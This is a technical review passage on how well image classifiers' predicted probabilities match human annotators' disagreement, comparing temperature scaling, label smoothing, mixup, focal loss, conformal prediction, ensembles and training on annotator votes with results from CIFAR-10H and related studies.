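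The same trade-off appeared when Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa. Its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the annotators fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very large errors, but it was also almost exactly right on fewer items. The average entropy gap went from −0.26 to 0.12, so the model went from being less uncertain than people, on average, to being more uncertain.

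To see how small the errors could realistically be, they also built "classifiers" by randomly sampling 20 of the 100 votes on each item. Two such samples had almost the same spread of errors. RoBERTa's errors reached much higher values, with or without temperature scaling, so the number of votes does not explain its poor match with the annotators.

Total variation needs many votes per item. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, and it is lowest when q equals p, if p is the true distribution. With only one vote, for class y, however, it equals 1 − q(y), which is the linear score from the first section with its sign reversed, and it rewards overconfidence. For log loss and the Brier score, having few votes adds the same amount to every classifier's expected score, so it favours none of them.

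That added amount can still be large. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of cyberbullying with five labels per comment, points out that even a model that knew how all annotators would split could not match five sampled labels exactly. For an image that annotators would split 60/40, the expected Brier score of a perfect prediction is 0.096 with five votes and 0.009 with 51. A score that looks poor on a dataset with few votes may therefore be close to the best possible.

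A different weakness of KL divergence and log loss is that one careless click can dominate them. If one annotator in 51 chooses a class to which the network gives a probability of one in a million, that vote adds 13.8/51 = 0.27 nats to the image's log loss, more than the average entropy of CIFAR-10H's votes. The same vote hardly changes the Brier score, but the Brier score also barely distinguishes a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred, which matters when the unlikely class is dangerous.

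The entropy gap ignores which classes are involved, and averaging signed gaps can be misleading because positive and negative gaps cancel. The classifier that always outputs 0.99 has slightly too much entropy on 900 images and 0.62 nats too little on the other 100, yet its average gap is only −0.01 nats.

### Does uncertainty rise on the same images?

Rank correlation measures only how closely the ranking of images by predictive entropy matches their ranking by annotator disagreement. It is 1 if the two rankings match and around 0 if they are unrelated. It was between 0.24 and 0.35 for the eight networks that Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned on CIFAR-10's recorded labels. Averaging the predictive entropies of all eight raised it only to 0.36.

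The networks did better on FER+, a set of face photographs in which up to ten people labelled each expression. The correlations there were between 0.41 and 0.55. The networks learned from majority votes on FER+ and from the dataset's original labels on CIFAR-10. But the two tasks also differ in how often people disagree, so the comparison doesn't show that voting helped. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), almost all methods for estimating uncertainty had correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with annotators' disagreement.

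Even a perfect classifier would not reach a correlation of 1, because many images are tied on annotator disagreement. On CIFAR-10H, the 36% of images with unanimous votes lower the highest possible correlation only to about 0.98. Chance matters more, because a single dissenting vote may be a mistake. Even if chance alone determined the order of the 68% of images with at most two dissenting votes, a classifier could still reach about 0.69 by ranking all the other images perfectly and above these. That is roughly twice what the networks achieved.

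Rank correlation does not measure the size of the uncertainty. A network with a confidence of 0.9999 on clear images and 0.999 on ambiguous ones could have a perfect correlation, even though its probabilities reflect almost none of the annotators' disagreement. Rank correlation is therefore most useful alongside a measure like the Brier score. A high correlation with a poor Brier score suggests that a simple correction of the probabilities might work, while a low correlation means that the network's confidence does not identify the ambiguous images.

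### Doubts about entropy

High predictive entropy can also have causes other than ambiguity, such as too little training data. Researchers often try to separate these causes from ambiguity by training several networks. They treat the entropy of the average prediction as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions as the part that comes from the data, and the difference as the part that comes from uncertainty about the model. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, doubt that these quantities measure what they are meant to measure.

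Wimmer and colleagues' main example is a learner with no information about an image that has two possible classes, so every probability between 0 and 1 seems equally plausible. The average prediction is 50/50, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The method attributes 0.50 nats of this to the data and only 0.19 to lack of knowledge, although the learner has no evidence that the image is ambiguous. If the image is instead known to be unambiguous but its class is unknown, the probability is either 0 or 1, with both equally likely. The total is again 0.69 nats, but the method attributes all of it to lack of knowledge. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the part attributed to lack of knowledge measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

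They then trained groups of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10's training data. The uncertainty attributed to the data fell as the training set grew, although the test images stayed the same. When they reduced the images to as little as 3×3 pixels, the uncertainty attributed to the data rose, as it should, but the uncertainty attributed to lack of knowledge stayed low even as accuracy fell sharply.

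They criticize how the total is divided. The entropy of the annotators' votes still describes how people disagree, but the criticism changes what a match between the two entropies means. A poorly trained network may be as uncertain as people are about a blurry cat because it has seen few cats, and with more training data it could become certain about the same picture. Comparing the probabilities of each class makes such accidental matches less likely but does not rule them out.

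### Deciding which cases go to a person

Many proposed systems act on confident predictions and send the rest to a person. In *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) mention doing this with images that are too ambiguous for a model to classify. This approach depends less on average calibration than on whether the model is less confident about ambiguous images than about clear ones.

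The classifier whose confidence is always 0.99 gives no such guidance at any temperature. If the person has time for only 100 of the 1,000 images, a random choice will include about ten of the ambiguous ones. Temperature scaling helps little even when confidence varies between images. With two classes, changing the temperature never changes which of two images has the lower confidence, so the person still gets the same images. With more classes, the order can change, but a single temperature can't encode which images people disagree about. Dirichlet-Soft can do somewhat better because it can lower confidence for pairs of classes that people often confuse.

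Disagreement between networks is another possible signal. On CIFAR-10H, at least one of the eight networks that Singh and Pakrashi trained disagreed with the others on 1,646 images. Annotators had also disagreed about 84% of these, compared with 64% of the whole test set, so the signal is better than chance. But the networks disagreed on only 22% of all the images on which annotators disagreed. That figure understates how well the networks do, because one dissenting vote in about 51 counts as disagreement, and a single stray click doesn't mean an image needs a second opinion. It would be more useful to measure how many of the roughly 1,200 most disputed images the networks flag.

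Singh and Pakrashi also argue that confidence matters even when the network and the majority agree. In use, nobody has the majority's answer, so whether anyone reviews an image depends on the network's confidence. Suppose a clinic orders a biopsy whenever the predicted chance of melanoma is above 5%. If the network gives 0.99 to a harmless mole and 0.01 to melanoma, the clinic orders no biopsy, even if four in ten dermatologists would have said melanoma.

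Sending such a case to one dermatologist would not settle it either. On an image that splits experts 60/40, two of them chosen at random agree only 52% of the time. The system has to report that experts disagree, so that someone can ask for several opinions or a more informative test.

A classifier can output a set of possible diagnoses. Conformal prediction sizes these sets so that they contain the right label with a stated frequency. A common version starts with the probabilities that a network gave to the right labels of held-out cases. For a 73% target, the threshold is set so that about 73% of these probabilities are at or above it. The set for a new case contains every class whose probability is at or above the threshold. If the new cases resemble the held-out ones, the sets will contain the right label at least 73% of the time on average.

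The coverage guarantee applies only to the kind of label used to choose the threshold. Stutz, Roy and colleagues tested this in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), using 1,949 dermatology cases with 419 possible conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the plausible diagnoses for each case. With a threshold based on voted labels, the prediction sets reached their 73% target for those labels but covered only 62% of the annotators' labels.

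Their correction uses the same idea as Monte Carlo temperature scaling. They drew ten labels for each held-out case from the dermatologists' distribution and used all of them to set the threshold. Coverage of the annotators' labels then reached 73% on average. With several draws per case, however, coverage is only proven to be at least 1 − 2α, where α is the permitted error rate, which is 46% for a 73% target. With one draw per case, the guarantee is at least 1 − α. A version that sets aside some held-out cases for a further correction comes close to guaranteeing 1 − α with several draws.

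The corrected method increased the average set size from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions, which gives a doctor more to consider. In one example, the corrected set included melanoma, which dermatologists had listed but the original set left out. The corrected method guarantees coverage only on average, so it can still leave out a plausible diagnosis in a particular case.

The 62% also depends on how Stutz and colleagues turned rankings into probabilities. A dermatologist's first choice counts fully, the second counts half and the third counts a third, so melanoma ranked second of two conditions gets a probability of one third. These weights are a convention, and the dermatologist may have thought melanoma much less likely. The rankings also don't show which disease the patient had.

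## Which training changes restore uncertainty image by image

Most training changes that reduce overconfidence lower a network's confidence on clear and ambiguous images alike. Only training on annotators' votes has good evidence of adding uncertainty mainly on images people disagree about. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, moves predictions most of the way towards the votes without extra labels, but it makes the network's uncertainty a worse guide to which images are ambiguous. Ensembles should add uncertainty mainly on ambiguous images, but the few measurements show little gain.

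### One target for every image

Label smoothing replaces the one-hot target with a fixed soft label. With K classes and a smoothing level ε, the recorded label gets 1 − ε and every other class gets ε/(K − 1). For ten classes and ε = 0.1, these are 0.9 and about 0.011, so the entropy of the target is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln(0.1/9) = 0.54 nats

A common variant of label smoothing spreads ε over all the classes, including the recorded one, which gives the target an entropy of 0.50 nats. In either version, an unmistakable truck gets the same target entropy as a blurry animal, about three times the average entropy of the human votes in CIFAR-10H.

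On the 60/30/10 image, a network that matches this target has a KL divergence from the annotators of 0.97 nats, compared with 2.14 for the near-certain prediction. On a picture that everyone calls a cat, the divergence rises from 0.001 to 0.105. If one image in ten is ambiguous and the rest are clear, the average falls only from 0.21 to 0.19.

The confidence penalty keeps the one-hot target but subtracts a multiple of the predictive entropy from the loss on each image:

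−ln q(y) − β H(q)

Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the recorded label's probability grows:

−(1 − q(y))^γ ln q(y)

The table shows the prediction that minimises each loss on a single image with ten classes and a one-hot label.

| Loss | Probability of the recorded label | Predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
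| Confidence penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.004 |
| Confidence penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Focal loss, any γ | 1 | 0 |

None of these values depends on whether the image is ambiguous. A weak confidence penalty hardly limits the confidence of a network that fits its labels completely, and focal loss sets no limit, though it slows the approach to certainty. With γ = 2, focal loss pushes the probability up about 3% as strongly as cross-entropy does when the probability is 0.9, and 0.03% as strongly at 0.99.

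Focal loss acts more selectively if the network cannot tell similar images apart. Suppose there are two classes and 90% of a group of similar images are labelled cat. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives cat a probability of 0.9, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.69. If 60% are labelled cat, focal loss is lowest at 0.54. Focal loss exaggerates the uncertainty where labels vary and keeps the best prediction at 1 where they all agree. But voting among annotators removes much of that variation from the labels, and a large network can memorise the rest.

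### Label smoothing and the ranking of predictions

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that label smoothing makes a network worse at ranking its predictions by confidence. Lower confidence everywhere would do little harm if the ranking stayed correct. Selective classification depends on that ranking, because the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other images to someone else. Xia and colleagues trained two networks on ImageNet and one on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel, and varied only the smoothing level.

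Label smoothing sometimes lowered the overall error rate, but networks trained with it made more mistakes among their most confident answers. To keep the error rate on ImageNet within 1%, they had to abstain on almost every image.

The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes, then counted each network's mistakes on the 10% of images it was most confident about. A network trained without smoothing made 168 mistakes, one trained with ε = 0.1 made 470, and one trained with ε = 0.3 made 905. Most of the additional mistakes were on sketches.

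Their explanation compares the slopes of the two losses. If pₖ is the true probability of class k, smoothing adds a downward push on that class's logit of

ε (pₖ − 1/K)

Suppose a network with ten classes is equally confident about two predictions, but one has a 95% chance of being right and the other 50%. With ε = 0.1, label smoothing pushes down the top logit with a strength of 0.085 on the first and 0.04 on the second. It therefore lowers confidence more on the prediction that is more likely to be right.

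This explanation applies to networks that have not yet learned all their labels. The target for each training image is one-hot, so the push is 0.09 whenever the top class matches the recorded label. Once a network has learned every label, the push is 0.09 on every training image, and any imbalance must come from earlier in training. Xia and colleagues did find the predicted pattern on new images, where, at the same confidence, the smoothed network's top logit was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones.

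That pattern also suggests a repair, which is to divide the logits by their overall size and use the largest result as the measure of confidence. This removed most of the harm, but made little difference for networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy. These tests count a prediction as right if it matches the recorded label, so they measure how well confidence identifies mistakes, not how well it identifies disputed images.

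### Mixup

For a random pair of images, mixup's blended image and target are

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

A new share λ is drawn each time from a distribution with parameter α. When α is small, nearly every blend is almost entirely one image. When α is 1, every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the targets for pairs from different classes have an average entropy of 0.5 nats. The same blend rarely appears twice, which makes memorisation difficult.

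Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, were the first to study how mixup affects calibration. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two other small datasets, mixup, label smoothing and the confidence penalty all generally reduced overconfidence, and mixup usually had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Mixup worked best with α between 0.2 and 0.4, while larger values made networks underconfident. The benefit disappeared when the researchers blended the images but kept the one-hot label of the nearer one, so they concluded that one-hot labels contribute to overconfidence. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, later proved that mixup can improve calibration when the data have many dimensions.

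Mixup's advantage mostly disappears if both networks also get temperature scaling. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared mixup with plain training on four datasets, using four ResNets and three values of α. Mixup had lower ECE in nearly 60% of cases before temperature scaling, but higher ECE in about 82% afterwards, including all 12 on CIFAR-10. There, temperature scaling lowered a plain ResNet-18's ECE from 3.33% to 0.65%, and that of a network trained with mixup at α = 1 from 12.1% to 0.94%. CIFAR-100 was the main exception, since all four networks did better with mixup at α = 0.1. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) also found that mixup can be worse than plain training after temperature scaling.

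Wang and colleagues attribute mixup's poorer calibration after temperature scaling to the label smoothing it implicitly applies. They rewrite each blend as an image and label shrunk towards the dataset averages, plus random noise. With α = 1, the larger mixing weight averages 0.75, so a quarter of each target moves to the average label. On a balanced dataset, this is the same as label smoothing with ε = 0.25 spread over all classes. In their tests, variants that blended images but kept one-hot labels had much lower ECEs after temperature scaling than variants that softened the labels, but they lost mixup's gain in accuracy.

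Mixup also assumes that the mixing proportions match the uncertainty in the blended image, so it labels a blend of 60% cat and 40% dog with those probabilities. In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), people who labeled such blends often gave probability to classes that were in neither picture. The blends also look different from naturally ambiguous photographs, such as one of a blurry cat that resembles a dog. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that blends look too unlike real photographs for the network to carry over what it learns about confidence.

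### When classes overlap

There is nevertheless a theoretical case for changing training instead of correcting the network afterwards. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that for some datasets no temperature can repair an interpolating network, even if someone chooses the temperature using the true probabilities. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

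- There are many roughly equally common classes, and many more training examples than classes.
- A fixed share of the classes overlap substantially with a few others, so the same image could belong to more than one class.
- On every training example, the recorded label's logit is more than ln K above all the others, and the other logits are close together.
- In the overlaps, the recorded label's logit changes little within a small distance of many training examples.

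Suppose an image in a 1,000-class dataset is equally likely to show class A or class B, and it lies close to a training image labelled A. The network is almost certain of A, and it treats B like the 998 classes that are impossible. Every temperature then gives B the same probability as an impossible class. The best compromise puts half the probability on A and spreads the rest over the other 999 classes, for a KL divergence from the truth of

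½ ln 999 = 3.45 nats

With ten classes the figure is 1.10. The theorem's lower bound on the average divergence also grows with ln K, and is larger when the classes overlap more. Chidambaram and Ge call the result asymptotically no better than random guessing, because the divergence from spreading probability evenly over all classes grows with ln K too. In the example, an even spread would still be much worse, at 6.21 nats.

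The assumption about the other logits matters most for real photographs. Chidambaram and Ge found that on CIFAR-10's training images, the largest logit averaged 14.6 and the second largest 0.4. But if a network gives dog a slightly higher logit than truck on a blurry photo of a cat, a high temperature can make that difference visible in the probabilities. With only ten classes, temperature scaling may recover much of the useful information.

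Mixup-style training helps because it also constrains predictions between the training examples. Where classes A and B overlap, the same point can be a blend of two examples of A, two of B, or one of each. The loss is lowest when the prediction at that point averages the labels from all these blends, so A and B both get substantial probability. Chidambaram and Ge prove that with this training, the average divergence stays below a constant, however much the classes overlap.

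For data with d dimensions, the proof uses blends of d + 1 nearby examples. On CIFAR-10, each blend would combine 3,073 images. The proof also assumes that classes that do not overlap are far apart, and that predictions are not too extreme outside the region the blends cover. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that blending two images is enough for neural networks in practice.

Their experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. On clean CIFAR-100, networks with temperature scaling had an average test loss of 5.50 nats, compared with 2.46 for mixup alone. Yet a very high temperature spreads the probability evenly over the 100 classes, which gives a loss of ln 100 = 4.61 nats on any test set. The fitted temperatures must therefore have been far from the best ones. The software may have caused this, since Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues report in *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) that common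 implementations of temperature scaling sometimes fit the temperature poorly.

### Choosing when to stop

The early-stopping theorem described earlier guarantees that a good stopping time exists but gives no method for finding it. Developers usually choose the epoch with the lowest validation loss or the highest validation accuracy. Berta and colleagues propose a different rule, based on splitting the loss into calibration error and refinement error. Calibration error is the part that the best possible correction of the network's outputs could remove. Refinement error is the rest, and it is small when the outputs contain a lot of information about the label.

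A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 reached its lowest calibration error and its lowest refinement error at different epochs, and its total loss was lowest at an epoch that minimised neither. Berta and colleagues therefore fit a temperature on validation images after every epoch, keep the network from the epoch with the lowest loss after this correction, and apply temperature scaling to it. They tested this rule on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with ten runs of two networks on each. The rule generally gave a lower test loss than stopping at the lowest validation loss and then applying temperature scaling.

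Whether this helps with ambiguous images depends on the validation labels. In the earlier example with 900 clear images and 100 ambiguous ones, the classifier that is 0.96 confident on every image and the ideal classifier are both perfectly calibrated against sampled labels. The rule would select the ideal classifier because its refinement error is 0.067 nats, compared with 0.168 for the other. Against voted labels, both have a refinement error of zero because both always pick the winning class, so the rule would not favor either one.

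CIFAR-10's recorded labels are closer to voted labels. Berta and colleagues used the recorded labels and did not compare their networks with annotators. If each validation image were labelled with one randomly chosen annotator's vote, the rule would favour epochs at which the network can identify ambiguous images, but nobody seems to have tried this.

### Ensembles and models of the images

An ensemble's average prediction becomes more uncertain only on images where its members disagree. Label smoothing lacks this selectivity. Xia and colleagues describe ensembles as a reliable way to identify wrong predictions.

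*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) found that because ensembles and mixup both lower confidence, using them together made networks underconfident and worsened calibration for three kinds of ensemble. The paper proposes applying mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident, but this still treats all images in a class the same way, whether or not they are ambiguous.

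The evidence on agreement with annotators is limited. Singh and Pakrashi trained eight networks, and averaging their predictive entropies hardly improved the rank correlation with annotators' disagreement. However, this average leaves out the disagreement between networks, which is an ensemble's main advantage. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) compared ensembles and several calibration methods with human uncertainty on CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-N and ImageNet-16H. Singh and Pakrashi say an earlier study of these benchmarks found a weak correlation.

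Another approach trains the network to model the images as well as their labels. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) used networks whose logits also define how probable an image is. One part of the training objective is ordinary cross-entropy, and the other rewards the network for giving real images a higher probability than images it generates. The researchers trained 11 versions with different weights on the two parts. On CIFAR-10H, a mixture of the two predicted people's answers better than either part alone, although no version learned from those answers.

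Chang Ortega and colleagues compare the result with a human benchmark of 0.55 nats, the cross-entropy between separate groups of annotators, but the networks that Peterson and colleagues trained on votes reached a lower value, 0.31. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the network has to generate images throughout training.

### Several remedies on the same images

The CIFAR-10H experiment by Gheibi and Ghazizadeh comes closest to a fair comparison. They trained the same ResNet-18 on 8,000 images with five kinds of target. The table gives averages over ten runs. Its first two measures compare predictions with annotators' votes, and the rank correlation is between predictive entropy and the entropy of the votes.

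| Training target | KL divergence (nats) | Brier score | Rank correlation | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted label | 0.57 | 0.194 | 0.29 | 7.0% | 85.7% |
| Label smoothing | 0.47 | 0.179 | 0.21 | 6.0% | 85.9% |
| Mixup | 0.40 | 0.150 | 0.25 | 9.8% | 88.2% |
| Annotator distribution | 0.36 | 0.155 | 0.39 | 1.9% | 86.9% |
| New draw from it every epoch | 0.35 | 0.155 | 0.39 | 1.9% | 87.0% |

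Label smoothing reduced KL divergence nearly half as much as training on annotator distributions did, and mixup about 80% as much. But both lowered the rank correlation, so networks trained with them concentrated their uncertainty less on the disputed images than a network trained on only the winning label for each image. Only training on annotator distributions improved both measures. Mixup would look like a good substitute if judged by KL divergence or the Brier score alone.

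Part of mixup's good result comes from its higher accuracy. A network that makes fewer mistakes gives predictions closer to the votes, even if it is no better at recognising ambiguity. Mixup's accuracy advantage might shrink with the usual 50,000 training images, because augmentation tends to help most when data are scarce.

In one control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each image another image's annotator distribution, and accuracy fell to 12%, close to chance. They take this as evidence that each image needs its own distribution, but the shuffle also gave most images the wrong class, so it doesn't isolate the effect of uncertainty. The class-level soft labels used by Peterson and colleagues are a better control, and they captured about two thirds of the improvement.

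The comparison leaves out the confidence penalty, focal loss, ensembles and the stopping rule of Berta and colleagues. No published study appears to test all these remedies against training on votes under one protocol, whether on CIFAR-10H, CIFAR-10S or ImageNet. Results from separate studies are hard to combine. For example, the cross-entropy against annotators was about 0.51 nats for the ResNet-18 trained on votes from scratch and about 0.30 for the pretrained ResNet-50 in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, which learned from ordinary labels and had only its temperature fitted to votes. That difference probably reflects pretraining more than how each network used the votes.

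### What the votes cost

Label smoothing, the confidence penalty, focal loss and mixup use only the recorded labels. So does an ensemble, but an ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation. CIFAR-10H's annotators earned $1.50 for 200 labels. At that rate, 51 votes on each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would cost about $19,000, and five votes per image would cost about $1,900.

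Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated smaller annotation budgets by drawing 5 to 50 votes per image from the CIFAR-10H distributions. They trained on these votes in three ways: combining them into a soft label, picking one at random each epoch, or shuffling them and using the next one each epoch. The table shows the cross-entropy, in nats, against all the annotators' votes on held-out images, averaged over five runs.

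| Votes per image | Soft label | New draw every epoch | One vote after another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Five votes already gave a large improvement on the 0.728 of networks trained on voted labels. This agrees with Pavlovic and colleagues' digit experiments, in which about six votes per image were enough to improve the match with annotators. Single votes did better than soft labels at every budget, perhaps because a soft label made from five votes is a fixed, inaccurate target that the network can learn too closely. None of the individual differences is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and every method did worse with 50 votes than with 25, so chance affects the results.

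Mixup reached 0.553 nats in the main experiment without any votes, about the same as training on five votes per image. The main reason to collect five votes is therefore to learn which images are ambiguous. At the larger budgets, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found a modestly higher rank correlation for networks trained on single votes than for those trained on soft labels. They did not train a network with both mixup and votes. Using both might combine mixup's accuracy with the votes' information about each image.
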